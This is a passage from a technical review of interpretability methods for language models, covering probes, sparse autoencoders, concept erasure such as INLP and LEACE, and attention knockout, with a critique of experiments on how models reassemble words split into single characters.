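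At the last token of such a word or name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, the probes soon failed to identify either "Wars" or "Star". Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole unit. This interpretation fits the findings of Kaplan and colleagues, who could decode whole words at the same position.

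They turned the effect into a score for finding such units. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probes at position $t$ give to the true token at position $t+i$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big),$$

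where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if position $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. The score rises when the probes lose track of the last token and of earlier tokens in the sequence, and it falls when they lose track of tokens before the sequence.

The score is a poor way to find words. On 500 Wikipedia articles with Llama 2, it returned about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words. With Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although some others, such as "gold medalists", are plausible units. Erasure is therefore a clear trend across many words, but it is weak evidence about any particular word.

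The word "erasure" may also be too strong. Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on all kinds of tokens, and the model may encode the same information differently at the ends of words. They tested only canonical tokenizations, so we don't know whether information about the letters fades in the same way when "France" is split into F-r-a-n-c-e.

### Letter counts that models do not express

Information about spelling can remain after the probes can no longer identify tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts had the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most instruction-tuned models scored about 40%. The Gemma and Qwen base models nearly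 always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the hidden state at the word's last token. In most layers, the probes predicted the correct count more than 80% of the time, even when the model then answered wrongly. For Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. Some of the information apparently never reaches that position, but much of it does and the model still fails to use it.

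Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks. They argue that their probes could not have memorized the answers, because no word appeared in both the training and test data. This split rules out memorizing words but not other shortcuts. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, and words with the same ending share several letters. A baseline using only word length and the last fragment would show how much of the 80% these shortcuts explain.

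They also claim that the last layers actively suppress the right answer. Measured with the logit lens, the final layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. However, this analysis included only prompts that the models got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up most probable by the last layer, so some shift towards it is inevitable. Repeating the measurement on correctly answered prompts would show whether the last layers favor the default answer even when the model answers correctly.

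The failure may also depend on the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in this study, scored 66.5% on Zheng and colleagues' letter-counting test.

### Probes trained on ordinary text

When a probe trained on normal sentences fails on misspelled ones, either the model has lost the information or it represents the information in a form the probe did not learn to detect. Probes often fail on much smaller changes than misspelling. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect false medical statements. AUC fell by about 0.10 when the writing style changed, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes rated language learners' proficiency from their essays. On new collections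 of essays, their agreement with the true ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.379 (1 is perfect). Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, apparently because they relied on language and topic. David and colleagues found that ordinary typos also reduce the accuracy of probes trained on clean text.

Training a new probe on the unusual text helps distinguish the two explanations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did badly when trained on one kind of task and tested on another, but linear probes trained and tested on the same data could still perform well. The information was present in each case, but the hidden states encoded it differently.

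Retraining a probe on altered text may not restore its accuracy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true from false statements and tested each one on the same kind of text it had learned from. The alterations included typos, extra punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unusual a text was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. On simple statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of at least 0.96 with the original text, but the AUC fell as perplexity rose. It also fell with rising perplexity on benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly.

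Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training data. Retraining the probes gives much stronger evidence for this than a failed transfer would, but the highest achievable accuracy may also have fallen, since enough typos can destroy the word that makes a statement true or false. The probes also read only the last token, and a nearby typo can temporarily rotate the hidden state there by a large angle. Repeating the test with typos kept away from the end would show how much this rotation affects the results.

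For a misspelled or split word, the results of both tests can be read together:

| Probe trained on ordinary text | Probe trained on altered text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works on altered text | Works on altered text | The model represents the information in much the same form as usual |
| Fails on altered text | Works on altered text | The information is present in another form, or the new probe does the unscrambling itself |
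| Fails on altered text | Fails on altered text | The information is missing, or hard for this kind of probe to read, or the text no longer determines the answer |

A baseline is most useful for the middle row. Success on scrambled words is hard to dismiss when the probe was trained on ordinary text, because it had no chance to learn unscrambling. A probe trained on scrambled words could have learned it, so that probe should beat a classifier that sees only the letters.

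### Sparse autoencoders under distribution shift

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that activates it. One example is the Base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found. If features correspond to concepts, they should carry over to unusual text better than ordinary probes do.

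Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using eight datasets with changes such as translated prompts and altered names. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B often transferred worse than logistic regression on the raw hidden states. One feature seemed to represent living rooms. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after translation into French, and the French phrase for "living room" did not activate it. Removing the features that another model had rated least relevant improved the probe's AUC by only 0.024, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

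By the same reasoning, if a feature for France stays inactive on F-r-a-n-c-e, the model may still have recognized the country, because the feature may respond only to the word's usual form.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of such failures. Hidden states vary mainly along a limited set of directions, and unusual input changes that set, while the dictionary still matches the old one. They measure the mismatch as

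$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

where the first matrix projects onto the main directions of the new hidden states, the second projects onto the main directions of the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that a larger mismatch puts both a higher minimum and a higher maximum on the extra information lost when one describes the new hidden states with the dictionary's main directions.

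Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts it to reconstruct the new hidden states. It needs only about 2,000 unlabeled hidden states and takes less than three seconds for the two main models. To test it, they replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions on prompts designed to induce hallucinations. This changed the model's prediction loss by 0.0406 with the original dictionary and by 0.0017 with the repaired one. In a related kind of dictionary, rotation alone eliminated the mismatch but weakened the effect of removing the most important features, so misalignment can't be the only problem.

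This repair would not fix the living room feature. It changes the directions that the features stand for but not the encoder, so the same features still activate on the same input. The researchers also tested it on newer web pages, financial filings and hallucination prompts, none of which involve deliberately split or scrambled words. To study such words, a researcher can run the same sentences in canonical and altered form and check which features activate on both.

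## Removing a word's direction from hidden states

A lens or a probe may find the word "France" in the hidden states of F-r-a-n-c-e even if later layers never use it. To test whether they do, a researcher removes the word's direction from the hidden states, lets the model continue from the edited states, and checks its answer. The model should do worse if it relies on the word.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's hidden states can contain information that the model barely uses. The study examined BERT, a model that fills in missing words. A linear probe on BERT's final hidden states identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet after this information was removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting the word at each position stayed at about 94%. Removing coarse parts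 of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose that a vector $\hat w$ of length 1 points in the direction that represents a word. Any hidden state $h$ is the sum of a part along $\hat w$ and a part at right angles to it. The dot product $h\cdot\hat w$ gives the size of the part along $\hat w$, so subtracting that part gives

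$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Taking the dot product with $\hat w$ again confirms that nothing is left in that direction:

$$h'\cdot\hat w = h\cdot\hat w - (h\cdot\hat w)(\hat w\cdot\hat w) = 0,$$

because $\hat w\cdot\hat w = 1$.

In a two-dimensional example, the hidden state is $h = (4, 3)$ and the word's direction is $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so the part of $h$ along $\hat w$ is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). Subtracting it leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to $\hat w$. This reduces the vector's length from 5 to 1.4 because most of the hidden state pointed along the word's direction. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, one direction usually accounts for much less of the hidden state.

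### Removing a whole property

A property such as gender or part of speech rarely lies along a single direction. Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors used directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data instead.

INLP starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. The nullspace of the classifier's weight matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$. Projecting the data onto this nullspace removes the components the classifier uses. A new classifier can often still find the property along other directions, so the researchers train one on the projected data and project again. They stop when no new linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common label.

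Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate strongly male-associated from strongly female-associated words. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network still got 85.0% right. INLP therefore removes only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. A language model may still be able to use what remains, because its feed-forward layers are nonlinear.

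Amnesic probing applies INLP to a model's hidden states and measures the effect on its behavior. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from removing any directions. The other supplies the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the output layer. If performance returns, removing the property is enough to explain the loss.

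The random control is essential because INLP can remove most of the space. For syntactic relations, it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12.3%.

### Smaller edits

Later methods remove much less. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single such direction hid gender about as well as many rounds of INLP. It attributed most of the extra rounds' effects to the loss of dimensions.

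*LEACE* (2023) (least-squares concept erasure) gives an exact condition for success. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equivalently, no component of the vectors may covary with the labels. Of all the linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that meet this condition, LEACE makes the smallest one on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

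The formula subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from $x$, then uses $W$ to rescale the space so that the data vary equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of $x$ to subtract. With 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the part-of-speech information.

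The choice of removal method can reverse a conclusion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments. The table gives accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal. "Random" means removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
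|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did in two of the three cases, so those large drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The drop to 86.8% with LEACE is much smaller, but it is better evidence because random removal barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy also came closer to its original level with mean projection and LEACE when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels again.

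Small edits also make it practical to remove a concept from every layer. *LEACE* edits the layers in order, fitting each edit to the states produced by the previous ones, because each edit changes the states that follow. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder method that also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the part-of-speech labels raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

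### The experiment on split words

Yang and colleagues applied a simpler form of removal to word recovery. They gave each model benchmark questions in character-level form and decoded the hidden states to find the canonical words that the model had recovered. For each of these words, they took its vector $w$ from the output vocabulary matrix and replaced the hidden state with

$$h - (h\cdot w)\,w.$$

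They repeated this in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, measured the model's accuracy, and compared different starting layers.

Removing the recovered words consistently lowered accuracy, especially when the removal started in early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the canonical tokens were decodable in the early layers, but removing them there caused most of the drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models need the recovered words to answer the questions.

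The number of words removed does not easily explain the pattern, because Llama has more recovered words to remove in the later layers. The pattern also fits the idea that Llama performs poorly on character-level input because it recovers many words too late to use them.

However, the early quarter may consist partly of question marks, option labels such as "B" and other single-character tokens that the model never had to assemble. Llama 3.2 uses the same matrix for input and output, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), so before the first layer the hidden state at "B" points exactly along the vector that the experiment removes. Removing that vector in the early layers could erase the option label, and a model that can't tell option B from option C will fail even if it has read every word. Repeating the experiment with only multi-letter words would distinguish between the two explanations.

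### The length of the vector

The formula that Yang and colleagues print removes the word only if $w$ has length 1, and vocabulary vectors have no fixed length. If $w$ has length $\|w\|$, the formula multiplies the hidden state's component along $w$ by

$$1 - \|w\|^2.$$

If $w$ has length 2, this factor is −3. In the two-dimensional example, $w$ would be (1.2, 1.6) and the edited hidden state would be (−7.52, −12.36). The component along the word's direction changes from 4.8 to −14.4, so the edit reverses the component and triples its size instead of removing it. If $w$ has length 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so three quarters of the component remains.

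The remedy is to divide by the squared length, as *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) does in its statement of INLP:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Yang and colleagues' code may rescale the vectors to length 1 first, in which case only the printed formula is wrong. If it doesn't, the error grows with the number of edited layers. If the layers themselves left the component unchanged, two edits with a vector of length 2 would multiply it by 9, and three would multiply it by −27. With a vector of length 0.5, ten edits would reduce the component to about 6% of its original size, so starting at an early layer would remove the word almost completely and starting at a late one would not. In both cases, starting early would do more damage even if the word were equally important in every layer.

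Removing several words raises a similar problem. If two vectors are not perpendicular, subtracting the second can bring back some of the first. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that INLP avoids this because each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Vocabulary vectors are not guaranteed to be perpendicular, particularly for pairs like "gas" and "Gas". A researcher can avoid the problem by computing perpendicular directions that span the same subspace as the word vectors and removing those instead.

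### Two vocabulary matrices

In the current version of their paper, Yang and colleagues decode words with the input matrix but remove them along vectors from the output matrix. This mismatch probably arose when they changed the lens after their preprint. It affects only Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the three models with separate input and output matrices.

In models with separate input and output matrices, a word's two vectors usually have little similarity. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between them in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Fitting a linear map from one space to the other raised the similarity to only 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also found the two vectors largely at right angles in several models.

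If $e$ is the word's input vector and $\hat u$ its output vector scaled to length 1, then removing $\hat u$ changes the input lens's score for the word from $e\cdot h$ to

$$e\cdot h' = e\cdot h - (h\cdot\hat u)(e\cdot\hat u).$$

When $e$ and $\hat u$ are nearly at right angles, the last term is close to zero and the score hardly changes. If Qwen is like the models in those studies, the experiment leaves the decoded word almost intact and instead deletes the model's tendency to output that word. A drop in Qwen's accuracy would then be weak evidence about the word that the input lens found.

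There are two easy ways to resolve this. One is to remove the directions of the input vectors from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states and see whether accuracy still drops. The other is to use the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, since these use the same matrix for input and output vectors, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

### Starting early means intervening more

Yang and colleagues remove the word's direction at every layer from the starting layer to the last. In a model with 28 layers, such as Qwen2.5-7B, starting at layer 1 edits all 28 layers, while starting at layer 21 edits only eight. An earlier start should therefore do more damage even if the early layers have no special role.

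Researchers have good reason to continue the removal through the last layer, because models can restore deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A split word may be even easier to restore, since attention in later layers can recombine its letters from the earlier positions.

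The shape of the curve gives some information despite the confound. If editing each layer did equal harm, accuracy would rise steadily as the starting layer moved later. A sharp change concentrated in the early layers, as in Llama, is therefore evidence that those layers matter more, although an error introduced early also passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it. To control for this, one could remove the directions of the same number of unrelated words from the same layers and compare the two curves at each starting point.

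*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a design without this confound. The researchers removed a direction for language from Qwen 3.5-2B in one layer at a time while the model was writing Chinese. Removing it in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%, while removing it at the last layer cut the share to 18%. However, this design makes late layers look more important, because no layers follow the last one to restore what was removed. Removing the direction from a sliding block of, say, four layers would be a reasonable compromise. Every test would edit the same number of layers, and the model would be less able to restore the word than after a single-layer edit.

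### Damage to related words

Deleting one word also changes how strongly the hidden state points towards others. If $\hat v$ is the direction of another word, then

$$\hat v\cdot h' = \hat v\cdot h - (h\cdot\hat w)(\hat v\cdot\hat w).$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that $\hat w$ stands for "France" and $\hat v = (1, 0)$ for "Paris". Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Removing the "France" direction also lowers the score for "Paris" from 4 to 1.12, although the edit was meant to remove only "France".

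This could produce a misleading result on the France question. If "France" and "Paris" have similar output vectors and the removal extends to the position where the model produces its answer, it would directly lower the probability of "Paris". The answer would then change even if the model had never used the recovered word "France". Removal that starts late would have the same effect, but it did much less damage in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so direct suppression of the answer is unlikely to be the main cause.

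Researchers often remove random directions as a control for unintended damage. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions from many models and compared each with ten random directions. In all 472 concept-model pairs, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept more than removing any of the random directions did.

Removing a random direction as a control rules out the possibility that deleting any direction would have the same effect, but it is a weak test. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction carries on average $1/d$ of a vector's squared length, so with 3,600 dimensions the removed component is typically about 1/60 of the vector's length. The direction of a word that a lens can decode probably carries more than that, so removing it changes the hidden state more. A fair control should remove a component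 of equal length.

Removing the wrong word is a harder test. For the France question, a researcher could delete "Germany" from the same positions and layers with an edit of the same size. If the model still answers "Paris" but fails when "France" is removed, the effect is specific to "France". If both removals do similar damage, the experiment has probably disrupted countries or place names in general. For a whole benchmark, a researcher could swap the lists of recovered words between questions, so that each question loses words of the same kind and number that are mostly irrelevant to it.

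Yang and colleagues checked for general disruption in their attention experiment on the France question. The removal experiment needs a similar check, because a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which information the model lost.

LEACE could reduce the damage further because, unlike plain projection, it accounts for how the hidden states vary. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a single direction is equivalent to LEACE when the hidden states have an average of zero and vary equally and independently along every axis, but a language model's hidden states don't generally meet these conditions. Applying LEACE to "France" would require many hidden states from text with and without the word, which is more work than looking up a vocabulary vector. An eraser fitted to ordinary text might also work poorly on single letters.

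### Information that survives

If removing a word's direction doesn't worsen the model's performance, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word. The model may represent "France" along several directions, and the vocabulary vector is only one of them. It may also store copies of the word at other positions, such as the question mark, or combine the letters again in a later layer.

Running the same lens again can't detect these copies, because deleting the vector it uses will usually make it fail whether or not the model still represents the word. Training a new probe on the edited hidden states is a better check. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used INLP to remove the intermediate entity from a model's hidden states in two-step reasoning problems. After at most three rounds, a linear classifier could predict the entity with no more than 10% accuracy. Narrow information such as an entity's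 identity may therefore take up only a few directions, though still more than the one a vocabulary lens uses.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) emphasizes that even a perfect linear eraser can leave information that a nonlinear classifier can detect. LEACE makes the class averages equal, but the classes may still differ in other ways. Suppose one class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often along some direction, and the other is always 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. A rule based on distance from zero still separates the classes perfectly, and a feed-forward layer could learn such a rule.

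Some newer methods also aim to remove nonlinear information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tests one on short biographies, with the goal of removing a person's gender but keeping their profession. On representations from a DeepSeek model, the supervised version could fully erase gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains new classifiers on the edited representations to check what removed information can still be recovered and what useful information remains.

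The same pair of checks would suit split words, with one probe testing for "France" and another for the rest of the question. But removing more information increases the risk of damaging the rest of the representation. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without causing such damage, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

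Removing a word's direction can also damage other information in the hidden states, which makes the test overestimate how much the model relies on the word. Any information about the word that survives the removal makes the test underestimate this reliance, so incomplete removal can't have caused the drops that Yang and colleagues found.

### Hidden states the model never normally visits

An edited hidden state may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why this happens easily. For example, all normal hidden states of one kind might lie inside a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of a state at the far right with the vertical position of one at the top gives a state $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center, which is outside the circle even though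 each coordinate is normal. The researchers also found that three common interpretability methods produced unusual states in real models.

Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal input never uses. In the pernicious case, the model's behavior reveals little about how it usually works. Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the claim being made, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still mislead a researcher who is studying one layer.

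Removing the "France" direction from the hidden states of F-r-a-n-c-e can create an unusual combination, in which the earlier positions still contain the letters but the state at the last letter has no component along the direction for the word they spell. Zero may also be an unusual value if ordinary hidden states have a nonzero average along that direction. LEACE handles this better because it leaves the average unchanged. An unnormalized edit that multiplies the component by −3 is much more likely to produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

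It is difficult to tell from the edited state alone whether this matters. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions depended on them. They then tested whether those interventions could be detected from how unusual the hidden states were. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from normal states had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the interventions that depended on the planted pathways were, if anything, closer to normal states than those that did not.

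A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced the neurons there back into the range they have in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The test identified misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

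Hidden pathways may also be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers barred the search from using the directions the model normally relies on. These experiments replaced or shifted hidden states rather than deleting words, so the percentages may not apply to deletion.

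Removal tests are easier to pass by accident than the interventions that Liu and Chen studied. Those interventions succeeded only if the model gave a particular new answer, which a random disturbance seldom produces. A removal test succeeds if the model fails, which many kinds of disturbance can cause. But deleting a direction doesn't have to be destructive, even when it is deleted from every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to derailed replies from all 80 layers of a model. In two sets of 50 replies, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction from the same layers changed the wording of most replies, but 19 and 23 still derailed.

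The wrong answers can also help show what the edit did. If a model answers "Rome" or "Berlin" after losing the direction for "France", the edit probably removed the intended word. If it produces garbled text or ignores the question, the edit probably pushed the hidden states into a state the later layers can't process. Benchmark accuracy counts both as wrong, so a sample of the answers would make removal results much easier to interpret.

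## Blocking attention between the letters of a word

Removing the direction for "France" tests whether a model uses the assembled word, but not how the model assembled it. Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers can test whether the model relies on a particular route by blocking attention along it and checking what the model can no longer do.

### How attention knockout works

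At each position, an attention head computes a score $s_j$ for that position and for every earlier one. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

To block a set of positions $R$, the researcher sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Their weights become zero because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, but the other weights must still add up to 1. *WISH* (2026), a study of attention heads in models that process images and text, derives what happens to them:

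$$a'_k = \frac{a_k}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}.$$

Blocking attention to some letters increases all the remaining weights by the same factor. If a head at the final "e" of F-r-a-n-c-e gives a weight of 0.5 to the "c", 0.3 to the "e" itself and 0.2 to the preceding word "of", blocking the two letters removes 0.8 of the weight. The weight on "of" then becomes 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.0, so the head's output comes entirely from the context.

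Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of neighboring layers, then moved the window through the network. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

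### Masking the letters of split words

Yang and colleagues applied the method to questions split into individual characters. For each canonical token, they blocked attention among the characters that spell it and left all other attention unchanged. In "What is natural gas?", the "s" of "gas" could no longer attend to the "g" or the "a", but it could still attend to every letter of "natural". They applied this mask from a chosen layer through the last one.

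In all three models, accuracy fell substantially when the masking began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Yang and colleagues conclude that information mainly needs to pass between the letters in the early layers. This agrees with the earlier finding that, in ordinary two-token words, the second token attends unusually strongly to the first token only in the first two layers.

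A late mask could also have little effect because it covers fewer layers, the same confound as in the removal experiment. Geva and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the window of blocked layers the same width, but their results depended on that width. Wider windows did more damage, while blocking a single layer showed no effect of the relation in GPT-2. A narrow window also allows what they call information leakage, because the blocked positions may have exchanged information in earlier layers.

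Yang and colleagues then applied the mask in only the first five layers and measured the recovery score in every layer. The mask lowered the score in all models and on all benchmarks. This drop is more direct evidence about assembly than the fall in accuracy, because the recovery score does not depend on whether the model can answer the question.

The text says the mask blocks attention from each character to the *other* characters of its token, but the formula also blocks attention from each character to itself. In the worked example, a mask that let the "e" attend to itself would give "e" a weight of 0.6 and "of" a weight of 0.4, while the printed mask gives "of" the full 1.0. The residual stream still carries the letter past the attention step, but the head can no longer attend to it.

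The mask as printed also stops single-character tokens, such as the question mark and the option label "B", from attending to themselves, so they must take everything from the context. A mask that blocked only attention to other characters would leave these tokens alone. If the code follows the formula, part of the fall in accuracy may come from damaged option labels. Blocking only each character's attention to itself would show how large this part is. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), by contrast, always leaves the first and current tokens visible so that the model keeps working in a fairly normal range.

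### The France test

A mask could also lower accuracy by disrupting the model generally. To check for this, Yang and colleagues masked only the letters of "France" in "What is the capital of France?" and compared the most probable answers. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18. Rome rose to 0.17, Berlin to 0.12 and Madrid to 0.07, while Toronto, Frankfurt, London, Nairobi and Helsinki were each between 0.02 and 0.05.

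These answers are all cities and mostly capitals, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for them. But this check covers only one prompt, and Yang and colleagues report no similar check for the benchmark questions, where they masked every word at once. Masking all the words could do a kind of damage that masking one word does not.

"Paris" also remained the most probable answer. Some information about France may have survived the mask, or "Paris" may be the model's default when it cannot identify the country. Asking for the capital of Italy with the letters of "Italy" masked could distinguish these explanations. "Paris" would be the default if it again came first with a probability near 0.18, while the letters would still be having an effect if "Rome" came first. The appearance of "Frankfurt" slightly favors the explanation that some information survived, because Frankfurt is not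 a national capital but shares its first four letters with "France".

### Where the freed attention goes

In the worked example, the weight on "of" rises from 0.2 to 1.0, so the head adds five times as much of the context to the hidden state as before. The model might then fail because it lacks the letters or because it receives too much context.

The effect of the extra context depends on which positions receive the freed attention weight. Many heads put spare attention on the first token of the text. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in GPT-2-medium in which the vector that attention takes from this token was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so weight that moves there adds very little.

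Blocking the first token is risky for the same reason. Geva and colleagues found that this lowered the probability of the answer whatever the token was. When they left the first position visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, so a third of the apparent effect depended on the first position.

Value zeroing avoids the rescaling because it keeps all the weights and deletes only what the blocked positions contribute. The head in the example would still give "of" its usual weight of 0.2 and take nothing from the letters. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared the two methods in a model that controls a robot, by blocking attention to the token that marks the beginning of the input. Masking the scores changed the attention layer's output more on average than value zeroing did, but changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations.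 The choice of method can therefore affect the result, and the size of the immediate change does not predict the size of the final one.

Another option is to keep the total weight on the blocked group but scramble how it is distributed within the group. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied models that must match a shape in one image to its copy in another. Blocking selected heads from attending to the first image while they processed the second lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 24.2 in InternVL3.5-8B. When the intervention only redistributed this attention without reducing its total, accuracy on matching exact shapes and points still fell by 15 to 32 points. Doing the same to random heads, or to heads with similar attention, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. Rescaling was therefore not the main cause of the failures.

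Scrambling would work less well for split words, because a head that spread its attention evenly over F-r-a-n-c-e would still collect all the letters, and the model might recognize the word from them. Value zeroing would be a better check on the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

### Routes around the mask

Information from "F" can reach the final "e" only directly or through the letters between them, because no position can attend to later ones. The mask blocks both routes, including the relays from fragment to fragment that *Inside the LLM Word Factory* describes. If the mask covers every layer, the "e" receives no information about the other letters.

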